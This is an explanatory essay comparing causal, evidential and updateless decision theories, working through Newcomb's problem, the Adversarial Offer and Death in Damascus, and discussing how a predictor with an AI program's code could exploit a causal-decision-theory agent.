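# How an AI's decision theory changes its behaviour: causal, evidential and updateless agents compared

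## Three decision theories and the problem that separates them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed it with people in mind, but the agent need not be a person. An AI system that pursues goals also needs a rule for turning beliefs into choices, whether its programmers wrote the rule or training produced it. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had done. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a much newer theory, picks a complete plan, judging it by the beliefs it held before it observed anything, and keeps to that plan whatever it observes.

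The three theories give the same answer for most everyday choices. They differ when someone else can predict, copy or simulate the agent. People rarely face that situation in a pure form, but software can easily face it.

### Expected utility and the word "if"

All three are theories of expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing after studying is worth 1 to the student, failing after studying −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. The student expects to pass with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.2 otherwise. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 +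 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

A lazier student might reason that he will either pass or fail, and that in both cases he would have had more fun without the books. The mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same whatever he does. So the formula has to use the probability of each state of the world *if* the agent performs the act:

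EU(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) · U(a, s)

Here a is an act, s is a state of the world (passing, failing), U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s, and Σₛ means "add up over all the states". The rival theories can all accept a formula of this kind, as *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) points out, but they differ on what the "if" means.

EDT reads it as ordinary conditional probability:

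EDT: EU(a) = Σₛ P(s ∣ a, x) · U(a, s)

The bar means "given", and x is everything the agent has observed so far. The agent treats its own act like any other fact it might discover. It supposes that it has just learned that it does a, and calculates how likely each state would then be.

CDT replaces learning about the act with bringing the act about:

CDT: EU(a) = Σₛ P(s ∣ do(a), x) · U(a, s)

The do( ) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a situation as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. To compute do(a), one sets the act to a, deletes every arrow that runs into it, recalculates everything downstream and leaves the rest unchanged. Older versions of CDT don't use graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives one by the philosopher David Lewis, EU(a) = Σ P(K) · U(K & a), where each K is a complete hypothesis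 about whether and how the act would influence each thing that matters to the agent, and the weight P(K) is the same for every act.

The difference between causal and evidential agents is easiest to see for some fact s that the agent cannot observe or affect. When weighing act a, an evidential agent gives s the probability P(s ∣ a), while a causal agent gives it P(s) (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*). These probabilities are equal if the act provides no evidence about s.

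### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the numbers differ greatly, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and nothing it does now can change what is in the box.

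| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Take utility to be dollars. A causal agent starts from some probability p that the million is there. Its act has no influence on the contents, so p is the same for both acts:

One-boxing: 1,000,000p

Two-boxing: 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

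For a causal agent, two-boxing has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of p. The agent therefore takes both boxes whether it is nearly certain the box is full or nearly certain it is empty.

An evidential agent uses a different probability for each act. Let q be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Given one-boxing, the million is there with probability q. Given two-boxing, it is there with probability 1 − q:

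One-boxing: 1,000,000q

Two-boxing: 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

An evidential agent takes only one box when 1,000,000q > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q, where q is the predictor's accuracy. This simplifies to q > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

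The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes. If r is the small prize divided by the large one, the evidential agent one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy q is greater than (1 + r)/2. With prizes of $1,000 and $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. An evidential agent that is already certain it will two-box cannot calculate the expected payoff of one-boxing, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares note that with such extreme starting beliefs, EDT can be made to recommend anything.

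Philosophers have never settled which answer is right. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing, while nearly half favoured neither. The disagreement persists partly because people say one theory "does better" without saying at what. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) proposes comparing the theories by how much money people would have on average if a policy-maker imposed each theory on a whole population. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. If everyone's beliefs are accurate and the predictor is good enough for evidential agents to one-box, the causal population ends up richer when Δ is smaller than r, which is 0.001 here. Otherwise the evidential population does at least as well.

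This is equivalent to the 50.05% threshold if the predictor would be right with probability q about either population, because then Δ = 2q − 1 and the break-even point is again q = 0.5005. But a predictor might get its accuracy from the agent's age, sex and education. Imposing a new decision theory on people changes none of those, so Δ would be zero and the causal population would end up $1,000 a head richer, however accurate the predictor had been. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the prediction is based on how the agent decides or only on something that usually goes along with it. A predictor that has read the agent's code is fairly clearly basing its prediction on how the agent decides.

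### Choosing a policy

UDT began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return some output Y. If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S, or a logically equivalent subroutine, on the same input will also receive Y. Dai treats the physical world as one more program with S somewhere inside it, so the consequences of an output include whatever happens in every place where that computation occurs.

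The post did not yet use the name UDT, and the theory soon changed. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out two versions. An agent running UDT1 finds the best output for the particular input it has received. UDT1.1, Dai's own improvement, has the agent find the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and do so before looking at the input. Such a mapping is a policy, a full plan that says what to do after each possible observation. In simplified notation:

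UDT: EU(π) = Σₕ P(h ∣ π) · U(h)

Here π is a policy, h is a complete possible history of the world, U(h) is the utility of that history, and P is the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before any observation. The agent finds the policy π* with the highest score. When it observes x, it does whatever π* prescribes for x. The theory is updateless because the agent scores policies without conditioning on x.

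An updateless agent still uses evidence. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a score for accuracy. The best policy is to answer with the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An ordinary updating agent would give the same answers. The updateless agent follows a plan that specifies an answer for each sequence of draws, so it can respond to the evidence without revising the beliefs by which it judges the plan.

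In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing before choosing, so its only policies are "take one box" and "take both". The forecast varies with the policy, so the expected payoffs are the same as for the evidential agent, and an updateless agent one-boxes when q exceeds 0.5005.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced under that name, is a close relative. An agent following it chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts the procedure:

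FDT: EU(a) = Σₕ P(h ∣ do(F(x) = a)) · U(h)

F is the agent's decision procedure, treated as a mathematical function, and F(x) is its output on input x. A functional agent imagines changing the answer to a calculation, whereas a causal agent imagines changing one physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator causes the other to show 7336, but no one who understands calculators would imagine them disagreeing while both work properly. Similarly, when a functional agent imagines two-boxing, it also imagines that the predictor foresaw this, so it one-boxes for an expected $990,000.

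The calculator comparison also shows where the theory is weakest. F has only one output on a given input, so asking what would have happened had that output been different means asking what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Such a claim is called a logical counterfactual, and there is no accepted method for working one out. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph of which things depend logically on which, and they say that discovering such a graph is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also say that FDT will need a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* questions whether the probabilities in FDT's formula have a clear meaning, since a probability function normally has to assign probability 1 to every logical truth.

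UDT has the same gap. Dai filled it with a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for whatever method would let the algorithm estimate the consequences of its own outputs.

### Two questions, six theories

CDT, EDT and UDT differ on two separate questions, so they do not form a single progression. The first question is whether evidential, causal or logical dependence between the agent's choice and the rest of the world should count. The second is whether the agent should choose an act after updating on what it has seen, or choose a policy from its prior. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) combines the possible answers to get six theories. The entries below show the probability that each theory uses.

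| Dependence that counts | Choose an act after updating | Choose a policy from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | EDT: P(s ∣ a, x) | Updateless EDT: P(h ∣ π) |
| Causal | CDT: P(s ∣ do(a), x) | Updateless CDT: P(h ∣ do(π)) |
| Logical | Updateful FDT: P(s ∣ do(a), x), on a graph of logical dependence | FDT and UDT: P(h ∣ do(π)), on a graph of logical dependence |

Of the six theories, only ordinary CDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Updateless CDT recommends one-boxing even though it considers only physical causation, because MacDermott and colleagues model the forecast as an effect of the agent's decision rule. Intervening on the rule changes the forecast, while intervening on the single act comes too late to change it. Newcomb's problem alone therefore cannot show which of the two questions matters, and further cases are needed to tell the six theories apart. Updateless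 CDT and FDT disagree in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the agent plays against a copy of itself, and EDT and updateless EDT disagree in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent.

UDT's place in the table is debatable. Dai meant it to be evidential, with the agent conditioning on statements about what its algorithm outputs. MacDermott and colleagues put it beside FDT because the two seem to aim at the same notion of dependence, but they warn that neither has a full formal definition. Under the published equation for FDT, the agent picks one act for one observation, as in UDT1. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent picks a whole policy, as in UDT1.1. The published version is still updateless in the sense that matters here, because the agent uses the observation x only to identify which output it is setting, not to reweight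 the possible histories.

The theories also differ in how much an agent has to find out before it can use them, which matters to anyone building one. An agent can apply EDT by watching similar agents face the same choice and recording what they did and what they got. CDT requires the equivalent of a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. MacDermott and colleagues say nobody knows, even in principle, what experiment would supply the numbers FDT needs. They suggest updateless EDT as a workable substitute. It needs only observed correlations, provided the decision rule is also observed, and it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly posed.

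A program can choose between policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent that keeps a list of candidate policies and computes an expected value for each, taking the worst case when it has several models of the environment. It then samples an action from the best policy. The program passes both the policy and the action to the environment, so a simulated Newcomb predictor can respond to the policy itself. Because the designers built the predictor, they know what logically depends on what in this setting.

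### When the theories agree, and why software is different

The three theories agree whenever every correlation between the act and the rest of the world exists because the act causes it. In that case, learning that one does a, bringing a about, and setting the output of one's decision procedure to a all lead to the same expectations, so the three formulas give the same ranking. This holds for the student's exam if studying causes the whole gap between a 20% and a 90% chance of passing. If some of the gap exists because diligent students study and would have passed anyway, the evidential figures overstate the effect of studying, though the theories may well still give the same advice.

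Planning ahead makes no difference either, so long as two conditions hold: the chance of observing x does not depend on the policy, and what happens after x depends only on what the policy prescribes for x. The value of a policy is then a plain sum,

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · V(x, π(x))

where V(x, a) is the expected utility of doing a once the agent has observed x. Each term can be maximised separately, so the best policy prescribes for each x the very act that an updating agent would choose on seeing x. A predictor who reacts to what the agent *would* do after some observation can break either condition. The forecast may change how likely the agent is to see x at all, or it may make what follows one observation depend on what the policy prescribes for another.

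A chess program satisfies all of this. Its opponent learns about it only through its moves, and Everitt and colleagues note that most AI research has assumed a similar separation between agent and environment. The assumption fails for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, where other things may contain information about how it works. A Newcomb-like problem arises whenever the agent's act is evidence about something valuable that the act does not cause. Mild cases occur in ordinary life, such as when employers judge whether an employee is trustworthy or parents guess what a child intends.

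Software can be forecast more accurately than people can. Anyone who has a program's source code, or a neural network's trained weights, can inspect it, make as many copies as their machines can hold, and run it in a simulation of the situation it is about to face. If they also control its inputs and any random numbers it draws, it will do the same thing in the real situation as it did in the simulation. An AI system therefore can't count, as a human usually can, on being the only instance of itself or on keeping some of its reasoning private.

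None of this requires a perfect predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If a predictor that accurate filled Newcomb's boxes, an evidential or updateless agent would value one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. A causal agent with the same information would still value two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing.

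## The case for causal decision theory, and where its agents are predicted to lose

Causalists, the philosophers who defend CDT, think an agent is right to value two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, however accurate the predictor is. The opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. An act *dominates* another if it does better in every possible state of the world and neither act influences which state is actual. Causalists hold that a rational agent never picks a dominated act.

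The lazy student overlooked the condition about influence. In Newcomb's problem the condition holds, because the contents of the box were fixed before the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Howard Sobel holds that even if the predictor were infallible, someone who took one box would have got $1,000 more by taking both. Others say that an infallible predictor would reduce the choice to one between $1 million and $1,000.

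### Good outcomes and good news

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out CDT in print in 1978, distinguished an act's "value", which evidential decision theory maximises, from its "utility", which CDT maximises. An act's value is how welcome the news of it would be, and its utility is how well it serves the agent's goals. One-boxing has the higher value, but two-boxing has the higher utility. Causalists say an agent should care about utility, since the aim of choosing is to bring about good things.

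The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* retells an argument for two-boxing that goes back to Nozick. Suppose a friend who helped prepare the boxes has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million, because taking both gets you an extra thousand either way. You therefore know the advice without looking at the signal, and you would know what such a friend would advise even if you didn't have one. One-boxing means acting against what you know any fully informed well-wisher would tell you.

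*Decision and foreknowledge*, by Gallow, gives a newer case without the $1,000. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, always hold the same amount. A predictor whose accuracy the agent does not doubt has put $100 in each if it expected the agent to take Lefty, and $10 in each if it expected the agent to take Righty. An evidential agent values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so it would pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. A causal agent is indifferent between them. An onlooker who could see into the boxes would think the payment a waste, since the agent could take the same amount from Righty for free. Gallow's diagnosis is that an agent wavering between the boxes controls its own confidence that they hold $100, which rises as it leans towards Lefty, and mistakes this for control over the money. Lewis had earlier accused one-boxers of "an irrational policy of managing the news".

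The obvious evidentialist reply to Gallow is that someone who pays $80 for Lefty ends up with $20, while someone who takes Righty for free ends up with $10.

Other recent arguments for CDT are meant to work without predictors. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, considers ordinary situations where the best act is clearly one that will not influence the outcome the agent wants. EDT has trouble with these situations. If an act is no evidence about an outcome, the outcome's probability given that act equals its overall probability. That overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities given each available act, so at least one alternative must score at least as high, and EDT can't rank the neutral act strictly first. Vassend argues that CDT can model such cases. The usual evidentialist repair, conditioning on the common cause behind a misleading correlation,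 does not work here.

An evidentialist might object that EDT only tells an agent how to act on its probabilities, not how to arrive at them. Vassend replies that if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, the theories no longer differ. The argument is more about how an agent should reason than about which choice it should make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further results of a similar kind. Andrew Bacon showed in 2022 that only CDT maximises the expectation of what he calls actual value, and Michael Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information.

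### "Why aren't you rich?"

The best-known objection to causal decision theory is that its agents do worse in Newcomb's problem, which casts doubt on the claim that they are rational. They take both boxes and mostly leave with $1,000, while agents who take only one box mostly leave with $1 million.

Causalists reply that Newcomb's problem is an odd case in which the predictor rewards irrationality. The textbook chapter compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people who fly economy, although buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. On this view, one-boxers do well because the predictor gave them better options, even though each of them chose the slightly worse one. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, whereas a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have had nothing by taking one.

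Causalists can also admit that it pays to be a one-boxer. Before the predictor has examined the agent, a commitment to one-box would cause the predictor to put the million in the box, so CDT itself recommends making the commitment and even paying for it. This doesn't settle whether a causal AI would rewrite itself to one-box. But causalists deny that one-boxing is rational for an agent that made no such commitment and now stands in front of the boxes.

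The reply is convincing when something unrelated to the agent's reasoning determined which options it got, but less so when the predictor has read the agent's code. A causal program then faces an empty box because it two-boxes. The causalist can still say, correctly, that the program can do nothing about this now. But the causalist is judging the act, while the critic is judging the rule that produced it.

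### Two kinds of predictor

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that philosophers have failed to agree because they leave the predictor's method vague. Neal describes a predictor that could exist today. It sorts people into categories by facts such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course and how tall they are, and uses the rate at which people in each category take one box. Suppose that 5% of people in a category covering 80% of the population take one box, and 55% of people in the remaining category do. A predictor using only this information can be right 77% of the time for one-boxers and for two-boxers. That is far above the 50.05% accuracy beyond which an evidential agent takes one box.

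Neal says that people facing this predictor should take both boxes, and supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem. Here the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills everyone's opaque box if most of the population would one-box, and no one's if most would two-box. A participant knows that either 80% or 20% of people one-box, and at first thinks the two equally likely. Participants who see themselves as typical will treat their own choice as a sample. Given that they one-box, the probability that most people do is

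(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

so an evidential participant takes one box. Yet if anyone finds a million, everyone does, and the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Nobody can ask them why they aren't rich.

The comparison holds only within a single population, though. If Sjölander's policy-maker imposed one theory on everyone before the predictor took its survey, each person would get a million under evidential decision theory and a thousand under causal decision theory.

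Neal argues that if you knew exactly which shared influences linked your choice to the forecast, you would take both boxes, whatever those influences were, so you should also take both when you don't know them. The evidentialist Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects this step. An agent's act is evidence about what is in the box only until the agent learns the cause, so the agent faces different problems before and after learning it and may reasonably answer them differently. The same objection would apply to the argument from the well-informed friend.

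Neal thinks that a predictor could reach close to 100% accuracy with human beings only by simulating their thoughts in detail, and that CDT would then recommend one-boxing, because participants couldn't tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. On this view CDT always gives the right answer. But Neal sets aside AI participants, which a predictor could copy exactly, and says it isn't clear that the right decision for an AI is the same as for a human. The argument for two-boxing is therefore strongest when the predictor knows only what sort of agent it is dealing with, which is much less than someone with a program's code would know.

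### The Adversarial Offer

The fact that an agent ends up poorer than others is a weak objection to its decision theory, because for any theory one can invent a problem that pays people for using a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make this point in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, and mention the philosopher James Joyce's reply that a causal agent in Newcomb's problem makes the best of its situation. They therefore looked for a case in which a causal agent could walk away without losing anything but chooses to lose money. Such a case would also matter more in practice, because anyone who can profit from causal agents has a reason to look for them, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to set up Newcomb's problem, which costs the predictor up to a million dollars each time.

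In their case, the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B₁ and B₂, for $1 each. The buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box it expected the buyer *not* to choose. Both believe the prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about its average winnings and has no way to choose at random that the seller can't foresee.

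| Seller predicted | Money in B₁ | Money in B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes B₁ | $0 | $3 |
| Buyer takes B₂ | $3 | $0 |
| Buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities that the buyer gives to these three predictions. They add up to 1. There is money in B₁ unless the seller predicted B₁, and likewise for B₂, so

P(money in B₁) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B₂) = p₀ + p₁

These add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂, which equals 1 + p₀ and so is at least 1. They can't both be below one half, so whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, it must think that at least one of the boxes has a 50% chance or better of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to it and costs $1. A causal buyer uses the same probabilities for every act, because its act can't affect yesterday's prediction, so it expects to gain at least $0.50 and it buys.

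For example, a buyer might think there is a 30% chance that the seller predicted B₁, a 50% chance that it predicted B₂ and a 20% chance that it predicted no purchase. B₁ then has a 70% chance of holding money and is worth $2.10 in expectation, while B₂ is worth $1.50, so the buyer takes B₁.

The seller is right three times out of four, however, so whichever box the buyer takes has only a 0.25 probability of holding $3. On average the contents are worth $0.75, and the buyer loses $0.25. Once the buyer has paid and seen which box it chose, it updates on its choice and also concludes that the box is probably empty. An evidential buyer makes the same update before paying, values either box at $0.75 and keeps its dollar. So do agents that follow FDT and, as far as Oesterheld and Conitzer can tell, the other theories that recommend one-boxing.

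The reply about bad options doesn't work here. At least one box always contains $3, so the causal buyer has the chance to buy it for $1, and it can refuse both boxes without losing anything.

The seller can also profit with less than 75% accuracy, as long as the predictions are better than chance. Since the buyer is sure to take one of the two boxes, blind guessing would be right half the time. With accuracy ½ + ε, the seller profits by replacing the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. If the seller uses $2.10, the buyer values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but gets contents worth about $0.95 on average and so loses five or six cents.

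### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain, since a causalist might object that an expected loss proves little when the two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations. The seller makes its prediction on Sunday, and the buyer faces the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for a fee of $0.20. The seller does not try to predict Monday's decision, and the buyer can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

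A buyer that refused both offers would lose nothing. But on Monday, a causal buyer treats its own Tuesday choice like any other future event. It knows that it will buy a box and that the box will probably be empty, so it expects to lose $0.25. It therefore pays $0.20 to avoid this larger expected loss.

This is a Dutch book, a series of deals that the agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer have an outsider make the prediction and fill the boxes, which the seller never opens. This answers the objection that in a proper Dutch book the bookmaker knows no more than the victim. The trouble comes from Tuesday's choice rather than Monday's, since an agent that followed EDT on Monday and knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20.

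Causalists are used to an agent's plans changing over time. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to one box before the predictor has examined the agent and taking both afterwards, because by then the agent can no longer influence the contents. EDT's recommendation also changes in the version with transparent boxes, once the agent sees the contents. But no such change occurs between Monday and Tuesday, because the prediction was already fixed on Sunday. The only difference is that Tuesday's choice is in the future on Monday and in the present on Tuesday.

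Some causalists would reject this argument. On a common view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent directly controls only its present choice, so a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational. This view might excuse the $0.20 loss, but it doesn't help with the single offer on Tuesday, which involves only one choice.

### Death in Damascus

The Adversarial Offer is a commercial puzzle similar to an older one that Gibbard and Harper took from literature. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death, a very good predictor, has already predicted where he will be and will wait for him there.

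If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and d is the man's probability that Death will be in Aleppo, then going to Aleppo has an expected utility of 1 − d and staying has an expected utility of d. If he starts with d = 0.4, Aleppo looks better by 0.6 to 0.4, and he begins to pack. But his packing is evidence that Death foresaw him going. As he becomes surer that he will go, d rises, perhaps to 0.9, and staying looks better by 0.9 to 0.1. If he unpacks, d falls and the recommendation reverses again. CDT always gives him a definite recommendation based on his current beliefs, but following it changes those beliefs.

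This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent that becomes sure it will two-box also becomes sure that the opaque box is empty, but two-boxing is still $1,000 better than one-boxing. When one act dominates, causal decision theory recommends it however the agent's beliefs about the prediction change.

CDT's poor result is easier to excuse in Death in Damascus, because both of the man's options are bad. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer has the same problem with the two boxes, since each box looks worse as the buyer gets closer to choosing it. But the buyer can also safely buy neither box, which CDT never recommends.

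### Can causalists repair the theory?

Causalists had developed several responses to Death in Damascus before anyone described the Adversarial Offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this kind of instability as an open problem that calls for a more general version of CDT, rather than as a refutation. The Adversarial Offer is a harder test of these responses because the seller is trying to beat the agent.

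**Deliberating to equilibrium.** Brian Skyrms and others proposed that the agent keep updating its beliefs about its own choice until they stop moving. The textbook chapter has an example in which this can be worked out. A demon that predicts very well offers a red, a green and a transparent box, and the agent may take one:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
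| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent starts by thinking the three predictions equally likely, red has the highest expected value, at about £103. As the agent leans towards red, it comes to expect that the demon predicted red, and then green becomes better. Let x be the agent's probability that the demon predicted red, and 1 − x its probability that the demon predicted green. In pounds, red is worth 90 + 30x and green is worth 70 + 60x, so both are worth £110 at x = ⅔. The agent prefers green when x is higher than this, which lowers x, and red when x is lower, which raises it. Deliberation therefore settles with the agent two-thirds inclined to take red.

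In the Adversarial Offer the boxes are symmetrical, so deliberation ends with the buyer equally inclined towards each. Each box then seems worth at least $1.50, and buying either seems better than refusing. Deliberation therefore leads the buyer to buy, but something else has to determine which box. If the seller can predict how that choice will be made, the buyer loses $0.25 as before.

Whether the seller can predict the choice may depend on whether the agent is a person or a program. Neal imagines a person in a similarly unstable problem who has a button that switches between one box and two, and a timer that will end the deliberation at an unknown moment. Each tentative choice makes the other look better, so the person keeps pressing, and the final choice is random from their own point of view. Neal argues that no realistic predictor could forecast it, because a thought about dinner or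 an uncomfortable chair would be enough to change the timing. This is plausible for people, but a seller who runs a copy of a program with the same inputs and random numbers will see the copy stop at the same place, and so can predict the program's choice.

Causalists also disagree about how to interpret the equilibrium, since the agent may well regret whichever option it takes. Frank Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the option's rationality, but Joyce disagrees.

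The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested that an agent should make only ratifiable decisions. In the causal version, an act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once the agent takes into account that it is going to perform it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not. In the Adversarial Offer, no option is ratifiable. If the buyer is going to take B₁, then B₂ holds $3 with a probability of at least 0.75, so the buyer should prefer B₂. The same reasoning rules out B₂. Refusing costs nothing, but it fails the test too, because if the buyer is going to refuse, both boxes are probably full and it should buy one. Some proposals rank options by how far they fall short of ratifiability, though the version in the encyclopedia covers only problems with two options.

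If the man in Damascus can flip a coin that Death can't predict, flipping it is ratifiable. The same coin would defeat the original seller, because a buyer that picks a box at random finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer have several answers to this objection. Ordinary CDT never strictly prefers the coin, since the coin can't do better than the better-looking box. An agent that breaks ties alphabetically still follows CDT, and it loses. Adding one cent to B₁ may be enough to remove the tie.

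The seller could also leave both boxes empty whenever it predicts that the buyer will randomise, since the decision to toss a coin could be as predictable as any other even if the result isn't. Randomising would then no longer be ratifiable. However, this doesn't reliably take money from an ordinary causal buyer, because a buyer that suspects the boxes are empty will decline to buy. A more effective method is for the seller to watch for randomising and remove the money when it sees it. Tossing the coin then *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT itself advises against it, and the buyer faces the original offer again. Detecting a coin toss in someone's head would be difficult, but a company that runs a program on its own machines could check whether the program had called a random number generator.

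**One reply denies that the buyer has definite probabilities for the predictions.** The proof that some box looks worth $1.50 assumes that the buyer has one for each prediction. Isaac Levi argued that agents cannot have probabilities for their own acts while they are deliberating. His argument doesn't block the proof by itself, because the proof uses only probabilities for what the seller predicted yesterday. The reply works only if the buyer lacks definite probabilities for those predictions as well.

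Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer that uses several probability distributions, including one on which B₁ is probably empty and one on which B₂ is, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option. Both boxes then look like losing purchases, so it refuses them. It still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better on every distribution. This is the most successful of the repairs, and it keeps the dominance principle. But the buyer turns down both bets although it knows that at least one of them would win. Many theorists have considered that irrational, though Seamus Bradley has argued that it can be rational for agents with imprecise probabilities.

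A causal agent could also follow on Tuesday whatever plan it would have committed itself to on Monday. It would then avoid the sure loss by declining Monday's offer, since planning to buy nothing is certain to leave it $0.20 better off than paying to cancel. But the seller made its prediction on Sunday, so the best plan on Monday, according to CDT, is still to buy a box, and the buyer still loses $0.25 on average. (An updateless causal agent would follow the plan that was best before the prediction, and would buy nothing.) The plan-based theory also has some strange consequences. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the relevant plan is the one it would have made before its first decision, the agent should one-box on Saturday, but only because the peppermint decision came before the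 scan.

One could also deny that the seller can predict a causal agent at all. But people are predictable to some extent. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. The denial would also mean that no deterministic program whose source code the seller knows can follow CDT, which they find unsatisfactory. They call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That seems fair for the orthodox theory, which has precise probabilities and no commitments. But not every theory that two-boxes must lose money, as the cautious buyer shows.

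### A causal agent facing someone who can model it

These results are derivations, but they yield fairly definite predictions about an AI system that actually followed orthodox CDT. Anyone who can forecast the system's choices better than chance can make offers that it will accept and lose money on. They can do this openly, because the buyer in the Adversarial Offer knows all the rules, including the seller's accuracy, and still buys.

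The buyer's average loss grows with the accuracy of the seller's predictions. With $3 prizes and a seller that is right with probability q, the average loss is 3q − 2 dollars, which is $0.25 at 75% accuracy and $1 at 100%. A seller could reach 100% by running an exact copy of a program in the same situation. If the price is $1,000 and the prize $3,000, a perfectly predicted buyer that cares only about average winnings pays $1,000 for an empty box. If a company deploys ten thousand copies of the system, the seller can make the offer to each of them.

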